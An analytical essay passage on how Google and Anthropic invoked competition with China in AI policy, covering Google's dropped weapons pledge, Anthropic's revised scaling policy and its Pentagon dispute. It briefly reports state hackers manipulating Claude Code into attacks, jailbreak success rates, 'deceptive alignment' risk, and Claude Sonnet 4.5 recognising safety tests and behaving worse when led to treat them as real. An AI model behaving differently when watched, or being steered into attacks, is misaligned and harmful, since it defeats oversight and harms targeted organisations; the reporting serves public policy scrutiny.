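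His most striking evidence was a cyberattack that Anthropic had detected in September. Hackers whom the company linked with high confidence to the Chinese state had manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 companies and government agencies. Claude had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation on its own, and people had stepped in only for the main decisions.

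Chhabra presented the attack as a warning of what China would do with AI as good as America's. It certainly shows hostile intent, but the hackers used an American model run by an American company, so no export control on chips would have stopped them. The attack is at least as good an argument for releasing capable agents more slowly as for staying ahead of China. Chhabra instead said the answer was "better AI for defense".

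Within a week, Trump announced that he would allow sales of the H200 to approved customers in China. Amodei said at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, "I think this is crazy," according to Brussels Report.

### A lead without a plan for spending it

Export controls let a country stay ahead without hurrying, as Amodei told Schneider, so they are an unusual thing for a lab to campaign for if all it wants is speed. Yet Anthropic also asked the White House for a vast expansion of power supply by 2027, and it justified that speed by citing American leadership.

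In the interview, the danger of AI itself was a reason for restraint, and the lead was meant to allow time for six months of safety work. Clark kept part of this argument when he told Congress that winning was not enough. Chhabra wanted "as large of a lead as possible" for military, economic and political purposes, and did not mention any point at which the United States should give up some of it.

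Anthropic accepted some costly limits on its customers, kept its Responsible Scaling Policy and supported transparency rules for itself, but it pressed hardest for limits on China. Amodei's own argument extended the safety-first rationale, while Anthropic's papers for the government mostly replaced it. The March submission and Chhabra's testimony explained why America needed to be ahead, but left out Amodei's view that America should use a quarter of that lead to slow down.

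## Google's 2025 revision of its AI principles

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. It cited the rivalry with authoritarian states to explain this change to its own rules, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic cited that rivalry mainly when they wanted something from the US government.

### The list of 2018

Google made the promise after a dispute with its staff over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used the company's AI to analyse drone footage. Kelleher (2018) reported in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* that thousands of employees signed a petition in April 2018 asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the partnership, and that dozens resigned the next month. In June Google confirmed that it would not renew the contract, and a few days later it published seven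 AI principles.

Google called them "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". Most were broad aims, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety. But Google added a list of four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy:

- technologies likely to cause overall harm
- weapons, and anything else built mainly to injure people or to help someone injure them
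- surveillance that breaks international norms
- technologies intended for uses that violate human rights or international law

The ban on harmful technologies allowed Google to go ahead if it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks, but the ban on weapons had no such exception. However, Google said it would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue, and would look for more work of this kind.

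CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* noted that Pichai did not specify how anyone would hold Google to the principles. Still, a flat ban is fairly easy for outsiders to check. If Google had signed a contract to build a missile guidance system, its employees could have compared the contract with the list of banned uses.

### The text of 2025

On 4 February 2025 Google replaced the seven principles with three: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". It also removed the list of AI applications it would not pursue, and Google's *AI Principles* no longer mention weapons or surveillance. They still refer to international law and human rights, with which Google says it will align through "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms".

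Google kept its general test that a project's likely benefits should substantially outweigh its foreseeable risks. The 2018 rules required Google to refuse an army's request for software that picks targets for drones, whatever the army's reasons. The 2025 rules let Google weigh the benefits against the risks, and a company that wants democracies to stay ahead may well count a democracy's military advantage as a benefit.

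### Hassabis and Manyika's explanation

Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology almost as pervasive as mobile phones. They added that the G7, standards bodies and individual democracies had since published frameworks that companies could use as a common baseline.

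In announcing the revision, Google described a "global competition taking place for AI leadership" and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. It said companies and governments with these values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and "supports national security". The announcement did not name China, use the word "weapons", or tell readers that Google had removed its list of AI applications it would not pursue.

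There is a reasonable case for dropping a total ban on weapons. Democracies need armies, and a ban on anything meant to injure people also rules out weapons that a country under attack might need to defend itself. If the best AI developers all refuse such work, their governments will have to rely on worse suppliers.

But this argument doesn't explain the rest of the list. The surveillance item banned only surveillance that violated accepted norms, and another item banned only technologies that contravened human rights. Democracies guided by respect for human rights would have lost nothing if Google had kept both. The common frameworks are also a weak substitute for these bans. Google said it based its annual responsibility report on a framework from NIST, the US standards agency, but that framework is voluntary and does not forbid any particular use.

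Human Rights Watch objected that Google had given up red lines it had set for itself, and said this showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law. Parul Koul, a Google engineer and president of the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED that the company had dropped the commitment without consulting its employees or the public.

In the post, Hassabis and Manyika defended the change by saying that Google would judge each project on its merits and stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. They said it would also consider whether a customer needed custom research or only widely available technology. This may lead to the same decisions as before in many cases, but Google weighs these factors in private, so its critics can no longer point to a stated limit and show that the company has crossed it.

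Meta had already let US defence agencies and their contractors use its Llama models in November 2024, despite its general ban on military uses. It too argued that democracies would benefit if American models outcompeted Chinese ones.

On the same day that it dropped the list, Google strengthened its Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, which sets out how it tests its most capable models for severe risks and responds to them. The new version recommended stronger security against theft and added a section on "deceptive alignment", the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control. OpenAI had left this risk out of its Economic Blueprint three weeks earlier. Google thus loosened its limits on how customers may use AI while doing more about what AI might do on its own, and only the latter concern belongs to the safety-first rationale.

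### The March 2025 submission to the White House

On 13 March 2025, Google and OpenAI both answered the Trump administration's request for ideas. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google welcomed the goal of American "dominance" and warned that "our lead is not assured". It complained that policymakers had for too long paid "disproportionate attention to the risks" and ignored how bad regulation could harm innovation and national competitiveness.

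Google talked about a global competition throughout, but it named China only in a passage about patents. It worried that foreign companies could use wrongly granted American patents to block AI developers, and noted that the number of US patents granted to China had grown by over 30 percent in a year.

Most of the submission was about removing obstacles. Google called a possible shortage of new energy supply the main near-term constraint on AI infrastructure. It said the compute needed for training had historically doubled every six months, and cited a projection that AI data centres would need nearly 40 gigawatts more power worldwide in 2026 than in 2024. It wanted faster permits, new power lines, and copyright exceptions that would spare developers "lengthy negotiations" with the owners of training data. Like OpenAI, it asked the federal government to override state laws on frontier models.

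Google's position on export controls nearly contradicted that of Anthropic, which had asked for tighter limits. Google said the Biden administration's tiered rules put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers", of which it is one of the largest. It supported more money for enforcement but wanted controls that preserved access to foreign markets. Both companies said they wanted America to lead, but they drew different policies from that goal, with Anthropic seeking to keep chips scarce abroad and Google seeking to sell more computing there.

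Google gave more attention to security than to safety. It wanted the government to be able to test frontier models for dangers that the government understands better than companies do, such as cyberattacks and nuclear or biological weapons. The Commerce Department would create voluntary tests, develop safety benchmarks and write guidelines for "responsible scaling". Google also wanted to preserve the government's existing restrictions on how agencies use AI for national security, although it had removed its own restrictions five weeks before.

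Google proposed an international norm of "home government" testing. An American developer would work with the US government on a narrow set of tests, and other countries would accept the results instead of running their own. This would avoid a lot of duplicated work, but because Google wanted the tests to be voluntary in the US, America's allies would depend on tests that an American lab could decline. Google also opposed "regulatory checkpoints on the development of underlying AI models", which would seem to rule out most ways a government could slow a lab down before it finishes a model.

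Google mentioned progress towards AGI and concluded that the government should make new efforts "to ensure American leadership and national security", without considering whether anyone might need to slow down.

### Hassabis on racing and slowing down

Hassabis was more cautious about speed in other public statements. In an essay for Fortune (2024), three months before the revision, he and Manyika wrote that human ingenuity would solve AI's problems "with enough time and care". Ten days after the revision, Axios published an interview from the AI summit in Paris in which Hassabis warned that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe. He said rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, which seemed "very difficult for the world to do".

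These views are compatible with the February post, because a person can want democracies to be ahead and still want everybody to go more slowly. But a government that hears both views may act only on the first, especially when the company leaves the second out of its formal submission.

By mid-2026, Google had moved from complaining about attention to AI's risks to proposing a regulator for frontier AI. Its *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026), published in June, proposed that the industry fund the regulator and a federal agency supervise it. Labs would publish safety frameworks, and independent auditors would check every year that the labs followed them, though the auditors' final reports would be confidential. Yet Google wanted the regulator's board to balance safety against "speed to market in a global race", and it still called missing out on AI's benefits "the greatest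 risk of all".

Hassabis went further in July, writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the field was locked in an "extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race" and that progress was outpacing people's understanding of the technology. He thought the technical risks could be solved "only if we give ourselves the time and space", but wrote that "we aren't doing that".

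He proposed an American standards body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices stockbrokers under federal supervision. Labs would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The testers would look for dangerous skills in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception and attempts to get round safety measures. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate "a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs".

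This would fill a gap in Amodei's 2024 plan, which had no way to make the American labs slow down together. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wanted something stronger, a federal agency that could block releases from its first day.

Foreign labs would be harder to regulate. Hassabis told Axios, in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), that the watchdog would answer to the US government and that he wanted it running before the end of the year. He said its rules could apply to frontier models from any country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* found it unclear why foreign companies would submit to American approval, since the only incentive he offered was access to the American market. A Chinese lab that sells mostly at home could ignore the watchdog and keep going while American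 labs slowed down. Hassabis hoped the watchdog would lead to shared international standards, but he did not explain what should happen if it didn't. In 2025 he had said that rules without broad agreement do not work.

Employees of Google's DeepMind were among more than 1,200 AI workers who asked Washington that month for help with a slowdown plan, Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

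Three weeks after his essay, Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, to concentrate on the wider questions around AGI. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the development of Google's Gemini models and reports to Pichai. In the messages to staff that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier", and Hassabis wrote that Google had "all the ingredients to lead from here".

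When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Hassabis backed him, though he did not control Google's own pace. He wrote that the "direction is correct" but the details needed work, according to Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, thought the idea was worth considering and said that AI's capabilities must not get ahead of safety. Manyika, who had signed a post about the competition for AI leadership in February 2025, said the only race Google wanted to be in was the one to get the technology right. Both remarks come from a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

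### One company, two arguments

In its White House submission, Google argued for speed to preserve America's lead and to gain the growth and scientific discoveries it expected from AI. Hassabis mostly cited the discoveries. He treated the geopolitical race as a fact about the world, and by 2026 he treated it as harmful.

He also argued for restraint because of the dangers of AI itself, including losing control of systems that improve themselves. Google's 2025 submission did not make this argument, and its 2026 policy paper dealt mainly with misuse and security.

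Google wanted the lead to secure foreign markets and American technical standards. Hassabis thought America's position allowed it to take the first step towards rules for everyone, and he hoped to gain time through a coordinated slowdown rather than a longer lead over China. Neither wanted the lead for the purpose Amodei gave in his interview with Schneider, which was to use part of it for safety.

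Google removed its ban on weapons work and asked the federal government to override state laws, but it strengthened its safety framework. In 2026 it proposed outside audits of its models, and Hassabis proposed tests that could keep those models off the market.

The 2025 submission replaced the safety-first rationale with the national-security framing, and the company partly reversed this change a year later. Hassabis used both arguments within the same two weeks in 2025 but never quite connected them. When Google deleted the list, it abandoned a promise that had limited what people could use its AI for, though the promise had never limited how fast Google could build it.

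## Anthropic's loosened training pledge and its dispute with the Pentagon

Unlike Google's deleted list, which covered uses of its AI, Anthropic's best-known promise covered how fast it would build. Since 2023 it had pledged not to train or release models above certain levels of ability until it had adequate safeguards. It withdrew that pledge on 24 February 2026. The same day, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, gave Dario Amodei three days to drop Anthropic's limits on military uses of Claude, and Amodei refused.

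### The original pledge and its exceptions

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. Each level paired a set of model capabilities with the safeguards they required. Level 3, for example, covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves. Anthropic used "catastrophe" to mean something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

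Anthropic pledged to pause training if its ability to build stronger models got ahead of its safeguards. It planned to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better methods as well as more computing power. It aimed to design the tests to give a warning while the model was still about a sixfold increase in effective compute away from the danger point, so that training could not pass that point between two tests. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause.

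In 2023, Anthropic rejected the excuse that breaking such a pledge makes little difference when other companies' models are just as dangerous, because it wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It allowed one exception, an "extreme emergency" such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that it was likely to cause a global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would loosen its rules only in consultation with governments.

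Anthropic widened the exception in the second version of its policy, in October 2024, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The wording remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which said that if another developer was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI had become, including its own, and press the US government to regulate.

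Anthropic put this in a footnote near the end. It opened the same document by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Many people took the commitment to be binding, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct that impression.

### What replaced it

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Its own plans include keeping at least its existing Level 3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The recommendations describe what Anthropic thinks every frontier lab would have to do to keep catastrophic risks low, but the company wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

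Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a well-funded group design a new biological weapon, and adequate protection would take nine more months. The 2023 pledge would have required Anthropic to wait, but the 2026 policy lets it go ahead if it estimates the remaining danger and explains why it believes the benefits justify that danger. It has to do this in a Risk Report, a new kind of document that it publishes every three to six months.

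Anthropic may now also use an excuse it rejected in 2023, that stopping would achieve little because other labs would continue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five labs each add two percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, making the total ten. Each can truthfully say that if it stopped, the risk would only fall to eight and it would lose its influence over the others. If all five reason this way, nobody stops and the risk stays at ten. When an argument of this kind plays a major part in a decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that it consults on policy changes, must both approve the report. This requirement is a real check on the chief executive, but the risks from each lab still add up.

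Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. It defined these, for now, as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year.

- If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
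- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are as good as theirs.

The first duty writes into a lab's rules the idea that a lead can serve as a safety margin. In his 2025 interview with Jordan Schneider, Amodei wanted America to spend six months of a two-year lead on safety. Anthropic now undertook to use its own lead in a similar way, but only if it was ahead of every competitor, so a long lead over Chinese labs alone would not oblige it to wait. The second duty no longer applies if even one competitor is careless. Anthropic therefore has no obligation to wait in a close race with at least one careless lab, which is the situation where the old pledge was most needed.

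### Whether the reason was China

Anthropic did not name China in the policy or the accompanying announcement. Its main argument in the policy was that if one AI developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen.

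In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons. The first was that the thresholds had been much harder to apply than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were already available by the time such studies ended.

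The second reason was that Washington had moved towards "prioritizing AI competitiveness and economic growth", whereas Anthropic had hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer. The third was that some of the safeguards for later levels might be impossible for one company to implement. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

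TIME's reporting supports the same reading. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. The competitors in these statements could include DeepSeek but are at least as likely to be OpenAI and Google.

The best evidence that Anthropic did not loosen its pledge because of China is that it also gave up a security requirement. Its 2025 policy would have required, at a minimum, security against theft by states for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. In 2026 Anthropic moved that standard to its recommendations for the industry. A company loosening its rules to beat China would have kept this one, because a Chinese thief who copied the weights would wipe out the American lead. Anthropic instead promised ambitious research into better security, which it had started by April.

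The rivalry with China probably mattered indirectly, though. Anthropic blamed the political climate, and labs, including Anthropic, had spent two years telling Washington about the race.

### The critics' case and Anthropic's reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz treated the change as a question of trust. He wrote that Anthropic had abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. He also noted that Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. That matters because a pledge is only useful if it binds whoever is in charge when keeping it becomes inconvenient.

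Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first. They argued that the pledge had made releasing a dangerous model more damaging to Anthropic's reputation. In their view, a lab that stopped training at great expense would also have given governments a credible sign that the danger was serious, which a report that admits to high risk while justifying a release would not do. They worried that other companies, many of which had copied Anthropic's policy, would now weaken theirs without adding the new reports. And if the problem is that no lab can stop alone, they wrote, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for laws that would stop all of them.

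Anthropic's defenders say the pledge had begun to distort the company's judgement. According to Williams and Freund, concluding that a model had crossed a threshold could force Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop, so the company had a strong incentive not to conclude that. On this view, Anthropic can be more honest about the risk without that requirement.

The timing of the revision gives this some support. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the new policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that crossed that threshold would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. In its record of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admitted that ruling the threshold out was becoming "increasingly difficult", and it published a report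 on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. The new policy then replaced this threshold with a much higher one, so a critic could fairly say that Anthropic removed the threshold just as its models were reaching it.

Williams and Freund eventually took a more favourable view. They thought Anthropic could have kept the pledge and fallen behind, kept it and used the footnote to escape, or dropped it openly, and they preferred the last. This is a reasonable defence of Anthropic's candour, but it concedes the main point, since they had never expected the company to pause. It also supports much of Andy Matuschak's 2023 objection about incentives. Anthropic kept the pledge while the safeguards were affordable, and built better ones because of it, including filters that block requests for help with biological weapons, but dropped it before the expensive levels came into force.

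In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Every company has that freedom, but the pledge had been meant to oblige Anthropic to pause. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still included the appendix on competitors.

### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

Anthropic set limits on the military's use of Claude in its contracts, not in its Responsible Scaling Policy. One of these was a $200 million contract it signed with the Pentagon in July 2025. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses, lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced these limits through both the contract and safeguards built into the models.

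In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the later court opinion. Fortune reported that Anthropic said the wording it received in negotiations "made virtually no progress" on its two concerns.

Amodei refused on 26 February. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) began with the case for arming democracies, citing the "existential importance" of using AI to defend the United States and "to defeat our autocratic adversaries". He said Anthropic had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks, where officials used them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. He added that he had never objected to a particular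 military operation and that he accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions.

Unlike his other objection, the one about weapons was technical and might not be permanent. He thought that fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement, might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted.

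Amodei objected to surveillance on democratic grounds. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Analysts can piece together only so many of these scattered records, but powerful AI could automatically combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for the whole population. Amodei argued that where such surveillance was legal, it was only because the law had not caught up with AI. A clause allowing any lawful use would therefore permit the surveillance he objected to.

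Amodei's limit covers only Americans, however. He supported lawful foreign intelligence work, so the limit does not protect Canadians or Germans, who also live in the democracies he wants to defend.

### The designation and the court rulings

The Pentagon had threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to remove the safeguards, and also to label the company a "supply chain risk". Amodei called the threats contradictory because the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that Anthropic was a danger to it. But they are easier to reconcile than he suggested, because an army that depends more on a product has more to fear from a supplier who can change or withdraw it.

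President Trump then ordered the federal government to stop working with Anthropic. Hegseth made the designation on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days. The restrictions also covered defence contractors that used Claude for Pentagon work. Amodei kept making the national-security argument after the government had used it against him. Soon after Trump's order, he told CBS News that "we have to defend our country from autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia", as Fortune reported.

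Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate it a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continuing to use Claude in its systems posed a risk that the law covered. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

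According to Press Rundown, Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeals court and was considering further review. Because the two courts ruled on different laws, one designation can be unlawful while the other remains in force. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's two limits were wise.

### What the national-security argument asks of a lab

The government can make a strong case from democratic principle, because voters elect the people who command the army and did not elect Amodei. He admitted that some of the surveillance he feared was legal, so he was asking the Pentagon to follow his judgement where Congress had not acted. A general could also reasonably worry that the software might refuse an order during an operation.

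But a company that declines to sell a product for a particular use does not stop the government from buying it elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help with the change. If democracies must stay ahead for fear that autocrats will use AI to watch and control their citizens, the same fear is also a reason to limit how democracies use AI on their own citizens. OpenAI's definition of democratic AI had included such a limit.

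OpenAI had also set limits on military uses, in usage policies it could revise on its own. The Pentagon's demand applied to AI suppliers generally, so any lab that wanted a new contract faced the same choice as Anthropic. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" can still have the contract restate existing legal limits, but those limits do not prevent surveillance that the law allows. At Google, more than 100 employees asked for limits like Anthropic's on military uses of Gemini, a year after the company had deleted its own limits.

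The dispute also shows that the argument can work against the labs that use it. Amodei had told Washington for years that AI would decide which countries held military power. An official who believes him has good reason not to let a private company set conditions on how AI is used, so the more officials accept the argument, the harder it becomes for a lab to refuse their requests.

### Anthropic's reasons and limits in early 2026

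In its revised policy, Anthropic justified continuing to build frontier AI by arguing that a careful lab does more good by taking part than by staying out. This was the company's original safety-first rationale, and it did not depend on China. Amodei gave the Pentagon the other reason, that democracies need powerful AI to defeat their adversaries.

Amodei wanted AI to strengthen the US military, as long as the government did not also use it for mass surveillance of its own people. He also wanted the technology kept out of autonomous weapons because of its failings. Anthropic was still willing to delay training because of catastrophic risk, but only when its competitors' position allowed. If it ever had a large lead, it was prepared to give up some of that lead for safety.

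Anthropic accepted firm limits on two uses of its models and lost the government's business over them. Those limits did not slow the training of the next Claude, but the training pledge could have. By withdrawing the pledge, Anthropic abandoned the part of the safety-first rationale that had given outsiders the most reason to believe the rest.

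## Anthropic's policy essays of January to June 2026

While Anthropic was loosening its own rules and fighting the Pentagon, it was telling governments what to do about AI. Amodei published essays in January and June 2026, and Anthropic published a paper on the competition with China in May. In all three, Anthropic wanted democracies to stay ahead, but it was much less consistent about whether anybody should use the lead to make AI safer.

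### How Amodei ranked the dangers

*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) appeared on 26 January, a month before Anthropic withdrew its training pledge. Amodei asked readers to imagine a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in about 2027. Its people might have hostile aims. If they were obedient, terrorists could hire some of them, or a dictator could use the whole country to dominate the world. Even a peaceful country might put everyone else out of work, or change the world faster than people could cope with.

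Amodei first discussed the risk that AI would have hostile aims, which he called "autonomy risks". He did not accept that powerful AI would inevitably seek power, and thought people who said so had mistaken a vague theory for proof. But he thought loss of control was a real danger, because training is unpredictable and tests may miss its failures. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests. When researchers altered a model internally so that it would treat a test as real, it behaved worse.

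Of the ways individuals and small groups could use AI to cause destruction, he feared biological weapons most. He thought AI might soon be able to guide someone untrained in biology through making one, and that an attack could kill millions. But he worried more, "likely substantially more so", about governments and other large organisations using AI to seize power. He did not say whether he also ranked this above loss of control of AI.

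Amodei ranked the actors he feared, from most to least severe, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On The Adolescence of Technology*: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other autocracies and AI companies. Amodei admitted that it was "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to include the last of these, Axios reported. He thought such companies could use their products to brainwash millions of users.

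A critical essay, *ai and nationalism are a deadly combination*, calls Amodei's reason for putting China first strange, since he had conceded that the Chinese themselves were most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI. It argues that how a government treats its own people does not show that it threatens anyone else, and that he should have asked whether China is aggressive. Amodei's essay does contain an answer, which is that nobody could safely rely on the good intentions of a country with powerful AI, because it would outmatch a country without it as completely as humans outmatch mice. But Chinese officials could make the same argument about an American lead.

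### A buffer to "spend"

Near the end of the essay, Amodei acknowledged a "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and staying ahead of authoritarian countries. He called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable." He argued that if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if every company in the democracies held back, the autocracies would continue. He saw no way to enforce an agreement for them to stop too.

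He thought "a slight moderation" was possible. Democracies would first deny autocracies chips and the machines to make them, which would delay those countries by a few years. Democracies could "spend" this buffer on building AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to win comfortably. Industry standards and regulation would keep companies within the democracies from racing one another.

Amodei had made the same argument, that a lead provides a safety margin, to Jordan Schneider a year earlier, but had left it out of his written arguments for export controls. He now published it and added the common rules that his 2024 entente strategy lacked, though he only outlined them. The laws he supported at the time required labs to disclose their safety practices but would not have made any lab slow down.

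Mowshowitz supports the export controls but read the passage as a commitment to keep racing. He pointed out that Amodei did not even suggest preparing to slow down later if necessary. Mowshowitz also quoted Harlan Stewart, another critic, who accused Amodei of reversing the burden of proof. In 2023, Anthropic had said it should assume that the worst cases might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. Amodei now wanted "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger" before anyone took much more significant action.

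This is only partly fair, because the 2023 statement was about how Anthropic should act, and Amodei was now discussing laws that would also bind companies that doubted the danger. He called voluntary precautions "a no-brainer", but four weeks later Anthropic gave up its most demanding one.

### Two scenarios for 2028

On 14 May, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), its fullest argument for an American lead. The company expected transformative AI, roughly what Amodei calls powerful AI, to exist by 2028, and thought decisions made in 2026 would largely determine who would be leading by then.

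The urgency came partly from Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, which Anthropic had released only to selected partners in April. With its help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to break further into American infrastructure.

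Anthropic divided the competition between countries into four parts: building the best models, putting AI to use at home, supplying it to the rest of the world, and remaining politically stable while it changes their economies. The company considered the first the most important and thought it depended mainly on compute. It did not think Chinese labs could make up for a shortage of chips by being more inventive, because finding better methods takes experiments, and experiments take chips. The lab with more chips will usually find more of these methods, and its advantage should grow as AI does more of the research itself.

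In the first scenario, the United States tightens its controls in time. By 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so when an American lab makes a major advance that year, China cannot match it until 2029 or 2030. The world economy runs on American AI, and Chinese AI companies have few foreign customers except other autocracies. America's advantage deters attacks and attracts allies, who provide a larger market and help write the rules. Washington also gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

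In the second scenario, the United States leaves the loopholes open. Chinese labs use smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and copied American models to stay within a few months of the frontier. China's models are slightly worse, but its government and companies adopt AI faster, and its military hackers get into more critical systems around the world. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap AI that is good enough for much of the Global South, and the CCP gains influence there.

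Anthropic warned in its introduction that China might be "even overtaking America" in the second scenario, but the scenario itself still has the United States ahead. The gap is also close to the one Anthropic described in May 2026, when it put American models "at least several months ahead". So the outcome it warned of requires little change in the gap between the best models, and Anthropic now counted a lead of a few months as a failure. The worry is reasonable, since the same few months could matter much more once AI is far more powerful.

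No American lab loses control of its AI in either scenario. Amodei had put that danger first in January, and a two-year lead over China does not remove it. Altman's two futures in 2024 also left out this possibility. Anthropic's first scenario is a good outcome partly because it assumes American AI works as intended.

### Close races and talks with China

Anthropic offered a safety argument for a lead over China. If Chinese labs were level with American ones or just behind, it argued, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments might put off regulating AI for fear of falling behind.

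Good evidence supports the second half of this argument, and some of it comes from the labs themselves. OpenAI told the White House in 2025 that America's lead was narrow and that companies therefore needed relief from state laws. But a wider lead might not have changed its position, because a company that wants fewer rules can always say the lead is fragile.

Anthropic's evidence for the effect on companies was mostly that Chinese labs are careless. As of the previous year, only three of the 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results, and none had published results for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. When the US government's testing centre used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese labs also often release their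 models' weights, and anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards.

These are good reasons not to want Chinese labs at the frontier, but they don't show that a close race made anyone careless. American labs were in the same race and did much better on the tests. They also compete with one another, and a longer lead over China would not reduce that pressure. When Anthropic loosened its training pledge in February, it blamed competition in general and did not name China.

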